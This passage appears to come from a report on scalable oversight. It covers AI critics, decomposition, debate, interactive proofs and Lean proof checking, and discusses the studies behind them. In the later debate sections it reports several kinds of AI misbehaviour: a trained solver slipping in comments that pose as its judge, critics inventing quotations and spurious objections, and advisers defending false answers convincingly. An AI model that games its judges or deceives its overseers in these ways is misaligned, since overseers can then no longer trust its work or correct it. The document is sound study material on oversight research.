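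They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers would alter a model's activations during a conversation and ask it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it didn't control. This might expose a model that deceives clumsily, but more capable models should be better at staying consistent, so the test could fail with the models that most need testing.

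Kim and colleagues offer a proposal with hypothetical examples and no experiment. They admit that it would be hard to evaluate, since every conversation depends on the person as well as the model. For code, at least part of the evaluation is simple. After the lesson, the reviewer predicts what the program will do with a new input, and then runs it. If the agent has taught them something false about the code, some of their predictions should be wrong, provided someone other than the agent chooses the inputs.

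### Go players and their engines

The Go community has had superhuman programs to learn from for years. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Within about two years, anyone could download a program of similar strength. Researchers who studied professional games found that players' moves became better and more novel after such programs appeared.

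A Go teacher who re-examined the data thinks the improvement is mostly memorisation. All of it comes in the first 60 moves, where players can copy sequences they have studied with an engine. Once the game leaves those sequences, they play no better than before. This is a serious objection, but engines may just have had more to teach people about openings. Researchers could test this by giving professionals unfamiliar positions that call for ideas from the engines' openings. If the professionals had only memorised moves, they would do no better than players of the same strength from before 2016.

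The same teacher worked at an online Go school from 2020 and estimates that about half its students consulted an engine during at least one game, and one in ten did so habitually. The games were unrated and had no prizes. Many students kept the engine open on a second screen and looked at it when they got stuck. Those who admitted it tended to say they were still making the decisions and the engine was helping them develop.

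These are one person's impressions of amateurs, and they rest partly on how closely students' moves matched an engine's. They don't contradict the research on professionals, who can't consult an engine in a serious game and so have to remember what they learn. By Krakauer's test of what remains when the tool is taken away, the same engine could be good for professionals and bad for students.

The teacher also doubts that people learn much by going over their games with an engine afterwards, since the right move looks obvious once it is on the screen. Code reviewers have the same problem, because a leaked password is obvious once a critic has highlighted the line, and agreeing with the critic feels much like having found it. This is one more reason to show reviewers the code before the highlights, and to test them without the critic. Yao notes that an MIT committee suggests something similar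 for students, who could use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment bans it.

### Learning fast enough

Even good teaching takes time, and the tasks that agents can complete get longer while a reviewer learns. METR measured time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks grow by about 21% during a month of training. A reviewer who learned to read code twice as fast would, after 3.6 months, be reading the same share of each piece of work as before the training.

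Some knowledge lasts longer than that. A reviewer who knows where the company's software handles money and passwords can use that knowledge no matter which agent writes the code. Practice can also help quickly, as it seems to have done for Jain and colleagues' raters. But no one can train a reviewer to follow work that is beyond any human. The grandmasters, who are among the people best placed to learn AlphaZero's moves, still missed more than half of them after their lessons.

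Some people therefore want to raise human intelligence. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and hopes that people made more intelligent by biotechnology could then work out how to build it safely. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly in the hope that brain implants would let people keep up with AI. So far its implants have helped paralysed people control computers, which is valuable but doesn't make them more intelligent.

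The biological method closest to use is embryo selection, in which parents having IVF choose among embryos by genetic scores. Geneticists estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Companies now advertise larger gains. Editing many genes at once might do more, but nobody has shown that it is safe or that it raises intelligence, least of all in adults, whose brains have already developed. Critics object that children can't consent to the risks and that the rich would benefit first.

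The greatest difficulty for oversight is the delay. A child born in 2027 won't be old enough to review code until the mid-2040s. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this because it begins with a halt, but without one, embryo selection can't help the people who have to oversee AI in the next few years. More intelligent overseers would presumably learn faster, but they would still have to study the systems they were judging and would need some way to tell whether their AI teachers were right.

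## How critique, debate and decomposition use the human judge

An overseer who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to answer a smaller question about it. A reviewer who would never have found a leaked password in 20,000 lines of code can confirm the leak once someone points to the line. Most scalable oversight designs rely on this. In critique, an AI system points out possible faults. In decomposition, a person or an AI splits a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. Researchers use the term "judge" for the person who decides, and the designs differ in what the judge has to understand and what the judge has to take on trust.

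### Teaching a model to find faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. They paid people to write criticisms of the model's summaries and trained the model to imitate them. One summary, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom and was criticised for not mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. The approach assumes that a criticism is easier to judge than the summary, just as confirming a bug is easier than finding it.

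In the main experiment, people who saw up to eight criticisms from the model found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. They might have believed whatever the model wrote, so Saunders and colleagues also had writers produce misleading summaries with a hidden flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers considered 73% of the unaided readers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided readers', so the help did not make people much less discerning.

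The model could also estimate whether a summary had any flaws. The researchers got better summaries when they chose between them using these estimates than when they used the model's written criticisms. The model therefore had information about flaws that its criticisms left out, and the researchers found no clear trend towards a smaller gap in larger models. A judge who reads only the criticisms has to assume that they include every flaw the model detected.

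Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. They trained it with human feedback:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
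2. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one caught the bug, whether it invented others, and how helpful it was overall.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and trained the critic to score well with it.
4. To produce a final critique, a search procedure generated 28 candidates and chose the one with the best score, after an adjustment for how many passages it commented on.

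Inserting the bugs makes the contractors better judges of the critic, because someone who planted a bug can tell whether a critique caught it, even if they would never have found it themselves. The adjustment for length matters because longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two is best for training.

The contractors who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They removed some of the bugs CriticGPT had invented and some of its trivial complaints.

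The people mainly filtered out false alarms. They often deleted the critic's comments but added their own less often. A company that pairs a reviewer with a critic in this way shouldn't count on the reviewer to find what the critic missed.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of its reports also didn't convince contractors that the problem was serious.

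The code in these tests was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread across many lines. OpenAI has since moved on to larger changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as a response to agents that write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz reports that the system reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. She also reports new risks that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks. Positive reactions can't rule out either risk, since a developer who relies on the system too much will probably like it.

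AI critics can now outdo experts at some kinds of review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a comparison of AI and human reviews that involved 82 papers from Nature journals and 45 expert scientists. On a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review scored 48.2%. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, so someone still has to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. AI reviews also overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did, which makes a second AI review less useful.

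### Where a critic makes people look

A list of faults informs the judge and also directs their attention. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that recent models draw many of their criticisms of research papers from deep in the appendix. In human-written reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR, the share of weaknesses relating to the appendix rose to 27.6% after these models came out. The most obvious explanation is that reviewers took up the models' points, though appendices may have changed too. If reviewers did take up those points, they presumably had less time for the main argument.

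A shared critique may also make judges' ratings more alike. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper on the basis of one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but anchoring would produce this pattern, and it would defeat the purpose of having four reviewers.

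One alternative is a tool that makes flaws easier to see without naming them. *ExCritique* (2026) tested an interface that displays many AI-written explanations visually, alongside measures of their quality, so that people can look for bad ones. Participants identified more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. Judges have to do more work with this kind of tool than with a list of faults, but they decide what counts as a fault.

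With either kind of tool, the judge has to understand each alleged fault well enough to confirm or reject it. They trust the rest of the work unless they search it for faults themselves.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

Sometimes even a single fault is too hard to judge. Suppose a critic claims that two parts of a payment system can charge the same customer twice. A reviewer who can't tell whether this is true might still be able to answer three easier questions. Can both parts run at the same time? Does each part check for an existing charge before making its own? Could one part charge the customer between the other part's check and its charge? The reviewer may need to read only a few lines of code to answer each question.

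Developers can also use decomposition to train AI. In recursive reward modelling, they first train a model to help with a task that people can judge, such as critique. People then use this helper to judge a harder task, which lets developers train a more capable helper, and so on. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of this process and don't know whether it will support further steps.

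Splitting a question into easy parts can still lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose the judge gets each part right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent. If the verdict depends on 20 answers, all of them will be right only 67% of the time. With 100 answers, the figure is 13%. Double-checking helps, but it uses up the time that splitting the question was supposed to save.

A missing question is harder to deal with. The three questions about double charging don't mention refunds, so a reviewer who answered them perfectly could still approve a system that refunds customers twice. Someone has to judge whether good answers to all the questions would show that the whole system is sound, and that can take as much understanding as answering the original question. If an AI chose the questions, the judge is trusting it to have included every question that matters.

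Parts that are each correct can also fail when combined. One part of a program may record events in London time and another in New York time, and a judge who sees only one part at a time will find nothing wrong with either.

An opponent could reduce the number of claims that the judge has to check. Suppose an argument rests on 1,024 small claims. Someone who disputes the conclusion has to say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten choices, only one claim remains. The judge has to be right about that claim instead of all 1,024, but depends on the opponent to find the mistake.

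The opponent in a debate may not be able to show where an argument goes wrong. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, every step looks plausible and the flaw is too well hidden for anyone to find. An honest opponent might know that the conclusion is false but not which half of the argument contains the flaw. Some theoretical versions of debate aim to rule this out with mathematical guarantees.

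### Debate and the single adviser

Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, taking turns to argue for their own answer and against the other's. A judge picks the winner, which receives a reward in training. The central claim is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because the opponent needs to find only one flaw in a false answer.

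For example, one debater claims that a code change is safe. The other replies that line 212 writes a password to the log. The first answers that an earlier function hides the password, and the second quotes the function, which hides only email addresses. The judge doesn't have to read the other 20,000 lines, but has to understand the function well enough to see that it doesn't hide the password.

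The weak point in the claim about lies is that a refutation works only if the judge recognises it. A dishonest debater can also allege flaws in a true answer, and the honest debater may need more words to explain why each flaw is imaginary than the dishonest one needed to invent it.

Early experiments gave the debaters an easily measured advantage. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debates about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where a rater sees only one side.

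Debate beat consultancy in some of these experiments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. However, debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can read the story themselves, so debate may have helped mostly by giving judges quotations from it. Similarly, the evidence alone helped Jain and colleagues' raters, but a one-round debate did not.

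### What debate did for 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hidden stories. They collected 507 judgements from people about scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. In one pair of statements, about American policy in the 1970s, the United States had either banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for research into them and given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

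| Arrangement | Size | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People did worse than chance before the debate because the researchers had designed the false statements to fit a common misconception, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft never flew reliably. About half of the participants held the relevant misconception, and only 20% of them chose the true statement at first.

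After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, both groups should have switched at about the same rate, so it did more than that.

The score of 57.6% is still close to the 50% that guessing would give. With 92 people, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this debate moved people towards the truth, but not that they ended up more accurate than chance. Thirty-nine of the 92 still chose the false statement after seeing two copies of a capable model argue about it, which is too many errors for an overseer who has to approve anything important.

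The single adviser hardly changed people's accuracy but raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did. About as many people abandoned a right answer as a wrong one. The adviser argued for each statement in separate sessions, so this is what one would expect if it was equally persuasive on both sides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider it unfair to compare debate with an adviser that has to defend answers it wouldn't choose. An adviser free to choose its answer would be right more often, and so would people who simply believed it.

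Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate. Among people who had seen a debate, with or without a later group discussion, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A company could therefore act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, though it would have to check that confidence also predicted accuracy among its own reviewers.

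The highest accuracy in the study, 65.3%, came from voting. Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate in different experiments, sorted them into groups of three afterwards, and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones. Weighting made a difference of only two groups out of 72. Voting alone should help, since a majority of three people who are each right 58% of the time will be right 62% of the time if they make mistakes independently. Discussing the question after the debate didn't help real groups, whose accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

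### The test on related questions

One of the experiments directly measured transfer, which is especially relevant to whether debate leaves people more capable. After the debate, 89 participants answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. For example, those who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was carrying passengers or on a test flight.

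Participants were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate transfers, but their test doesn't support this. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, and the p-value for the comparison with guessing is 1.0. The p-value is this high partly because they corrected for the number of tests they ran, but without the correction it would still be about 0.14, which is weak evidence.

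Their main argument is that people did about as well on the related question (58.4%) as others did on the question they had seen debated (57.6%). But this comparison is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the debate could have helped much less with related questions and still produced these numbers. Matching 57.6% also doesn't prove much, because that score is itself hard to distinguish from chance.

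The questions also differed before and after the debate, so some of the apparent gain could come from a difference in difficulty. A better test would have a second group answer the related questions without seeing a debate. It would need about 300 people in the debate group just to reliably distinguish 58% from guessing.

Even a clear success would have shown a modest kind of transfer. The sample debate mentions that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and anyone who remembers this can work out the answer about the crash. They would have learned a useful fact, but not how to tell a good argument from a bad one.

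### When the judge is another AI

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of three small open models improved significantly, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. They are therefore hard to compare with people, who started out knowing much less.

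Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their setup, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second critiques the solution and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Developers could use these verdicts as training rewards, but the study measured only their accuracy.

Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually worked through the problem itself before deciding. In the other two, the critic had no advantage, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

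Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but people show a similar pattern. The judge that summarises resembles the code reviewer who passes the critic's flags along. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of argument changed hardly any verdicts, so a single critique may be enough when the only aim is to judge a finished answer.

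### Letting the advisers agree

Debaters can't concede, even when they discover they are wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested an alternative in which they can. Two models that have given different answers to a question look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five rounds. The judge, a weaker model, reads the whole exchange and decides.

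The researchers used expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was initially right. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. They scored 57.0% when they only read each adviser's independent reasoning, so debate was worse than no exchange between the advisers.

The judge contributed little to cooperation's apparent win. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. When they agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected it. Automatically accepting the agreed answers would have produced almost the same results. Always following the stronger adviser, which was right on 64.6% of the questions by itself, would have done slightly better.

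Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage with more capable judges, which did about three percentage points better with debate. This is probably because capable judges can learn from an open disagreement but have little to evaluate once the advisers have settled it. The researchers acknowledge that the method also assumes honest advisers. The study had no human judges, but many people would probably accept a unanimous recommendation from two models that know more than they do.

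### Models that learn to persuade their judges

All of these experiments used finished models. A model in training can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is one form of reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task well. It can happen with human judges too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but false.

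Even picking among finished answers can have this effect. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 solutions to a programming problem and kept the one that a judge working alone liked best. The more solutions they chose from, the more often the chosen solution convinced the judge and the less often it was correct. Adding a critic removed the effect, though the study used only ten problems.

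Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments into its solutions, pretending to be the judge or an opposing critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

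Training with a critic prevented most of this. The same model played both roles. As the solver, it earned a reward for convincing the judge, and as the critic, for persuading the judge not to approve. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed at its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because, on work with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid a decline.

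The critic also learned to persuade. Early versions wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found convincing whatever their merit, until the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and put its accusations in capital letters. Instructing the critic to be an honest broker made no difference, because training rewarded it only for winning.

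In a similar experiment, *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) found that solutions became more accurate while critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. So a debate can improve the work under review even when the arguments are partly dishonest. That may be acceptable for a developer who wants better solutions, but it is a serious problem for a person who has to decide based on the arguments.

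The judges in both training experiments were models that didn't change during training. Human judges might notice a trick the tenth time they see it, and most would presumably not fall for a solution presented as its own judge. But they tire, they seldom find out that a model fooled them, and training would select for tricks that work on them. Kenton and colleagues also found that a ready-made critic not trained alongside the solver gave no benefit. A developer who trained a coding agent against a critic bought from another company might therefore get much less protection than these results suggest.

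### How much depends on the judge

The table ranks the designs from most to least dependent on the judge's internal capability. No experiment has compared them all, so the ranking is based on what each design requires of the judge and on the results above.

| Design | What the judge sees | What the judge must still understand | What the judge takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | One side of the case | Enough to think of the other side | The adviser's choice of facts |
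| Critique | The work and a list of alleged faults | Whether each fault is real, and where else to look | That the critic missed nothing serious |
| Decomposition | Many small questions | Each answer, and whether the parts cover the whole | The way someone else split the question |
| Debate | Two opposing cases | Whether a reply answers the objection | That an opponent would find and raise any serious flaw |
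| Disagreement resolution | An exchange that usually ends in agreement | Very little in practice | That the advisers are honest and don't agree on a mistake |

The single adviser comes first in the table because only the judge can object to its advice. Critique supplies objections, but a judge who approves the work is assuming that everything the critic didn't mention is fine. Decomposition makes each judgement easier, but it adds a hard judgement about how the task was split, and its place above debate is the least certain in the table. In debate, the opponent has a reason to look for problems the judge would miss, although two copies of the same model may both miss the same problems.

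Designs further down the table require less of the judge but rely more on the AI systems, so they aren't necessarily safer. If the AI systems fail together, the judge is less likely to notice. Giving judges a demanding role doesn't make them capable either, since the people with a single adviser became more confident without becoming more accurate.

An employer can test a design with its own staff. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking two things before using debate with an AI judge, and both apply to a code reviewer with a critic. The critic should be better than the reviewer alone at telling sound code from faulty code, which the employer can measure by planting faults. The reviewer should also test the critic's claims. To check this, the employer could plant false reports of faults among the critic's flags and count how many the reviewer accepts.

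## Checking work that no one fully understands

Critique, decomposition and debate all require the judge to follow at least part of an argument, but sometimes an overseer can check an answer without following any argument. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding the two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer, but the person checking them doesn't need to know how anyone found them. If all AI work came with a check like this, overseers would only have to understand the check.

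### A weak checker and a strong prover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak checker tests the claims of a much more powerful prover. A well-known illustration involves a colour-blind man with two balls that look identical to him. His friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her, she would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. After ten right answers, he can be almost certain that she sees a difference, although he still can't see it himself.

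This differs slightly from what she claimed, because both balls could be red, with a scratch on one of them. The man can run the test without colour vision, but he has to understand what passing it would prove.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a language model about a claim. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If the claim fails a check, the person rejects it. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If they run out of rounds first, they reject it.

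In a classical interactive proof, the checker is an algorithm that never slips. People do slip, so Zhang and colleagues use two numbers for each round. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A round can be relied on to catch a false claim only if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the fault, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

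*q̄* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

One of their examples is multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an AI claims that table C is the product of tables A and B. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column of C, adds up the columns whose coins came up heads, and checks the result against the total calculated from A and B. For tables with 20 rows and 20 columns, this takes 2,340 arithmetic steps, compared with 15,600 for the full multiplication.

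If C contains a mistake, the totals disagree at least half the time. However the other coins land, including a column with a wrong number changes the discrepancy between the totals, so at most one result of that column's coin toss can make them agree. *q* is therefore 0.5.

If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A false claim then has up to a 5.03% chance of passing five rounds and up to a 2.8% chance of passing six, so keeping the risk below 5% requires six rounds. But a true claim also has to pass all six. If any slip by the reviewer can lead to a rejection, the chance of accepting a true claim could be as low as 0.9⁶ = 53%. The table repeats the calculation for other reviewers, assuming that the AI always supplies the right details.

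| Checks carried out correctly | Rounds needed | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 4.7% | 26% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |

A careless reviewer can therefore still be safe, because an extra round makes up for the slips, but such a reviewer may reject most of the good work.

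The limit on false claims holds whatever the AI says, even if it adapts its answers to the reviewer's earlier questions. In the proof, the evidence starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/*q̄* (about 1.8 in the example) with each pass, and drops to zero with a failure. If the claim is false, the chance of a pass is at most *q̄*, so the evidence does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20, which is the 5% the reviewer wanted.

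### Where the two numbers come from

The guarantee depends on knowing *q* and *c*, and nobody has measured *c* with real people. The value of *c* has to hold for every reply the AI might give, including accurate replies that it deliberately words confusingly, so an average success rate over many reviewers and tasks doesn't establish it.

The value of *q* has to come from the task, and for many tasks it is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser who reviews a timetable for ten conference sessions against 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the timetable breaks one requirement and the organiser checks one at random each round, a check finds the problem once in 100 times. With *c* at 90%, the organiser would need 332 rounds to get the risk below 5%, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

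A single leaked password in 20,000 lines of code is even harder to find by random checks, because it may affect only one line. The matrix check works because one wrong number affects at least half of the totals the reviewer might ask for.

Questioning an AI without checks of this kind doesn't ensure that its wrong answers are caught. Zhang and colleagues had one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenge the answers of a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any prescribed checks. When Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model. But when Sonnet answered normally on harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. Haiku's approval therefore didn't indicate that an answer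 was correct, probably because Haiku couldn't check answers at that level.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest case for trusting work that no one has understood, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Such a proof spells out each step in terms of the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean to write and check these proofs, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

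Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, which confirms that each step of a proof follows the rules of logic. Similarly, a chess referee can confirm that every move was legal without knowing why the players made it. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The proof can come from an AI or from a careless or dishonest person, as long as the kernel works and the statement being proved is the one people care about.

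AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than any person will read.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the false proof exploited a programming mistake, which his team fixed within an hour of the report. The proof had also passed an old version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Another checker shared the kernel's bug because its developer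 had copied that part of the kernel's design. Proof checkers, like AI reviewers, add less protection when they make the same mistakes.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, and the software that runs the kernel could still have bugs. The extra kernels also can't yet handle the largest projects. Even so, overseers are in an unusually good position, because the part they have to trust is small enough for experts to study, rebuild and attack.

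### 722 manuscripts and an enormous theorem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

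Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. Still, the three withdrawals are weak evidence for formal checking, because they all came from one error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code.

The classification of finite simple groups is better evidence. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians took some 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these building blocks was complete. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes directing dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors the agents found were minor, such as misprints and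 missing conditions, but they had to make 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

The most serious problem involved a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a flaw in a published argument for it and took another route. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The experts' understanding had led them to the right conclusion but had not kept them from publishing a faulty proof. A purely formal check of that proof would have failed without revealing whether the theorem was wrong.

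### Reading the statement

Before people rely on a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

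Lean would block any proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a statement that was too weak. If someone had mistakenly added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, for example, the statement would be true and easy to prove. Only a reader who knew the intended theorem would notice that the added condition had made it almost trivial.

Some statements are so long that they need checking too. Xena reports that the definitions behind Axiom's theorem take up around 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library, and that the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the theorem's list. The author considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against some mistakes. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false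 and no proof could exist. But if a definition had let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would be no evidence against the mistake.

Readers also need to check which statement the code proves. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

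A written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a sound one without reporting the fault. An unreported fault matters to people who study the written proof to learn why the theorem is true, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the formal statement is right.

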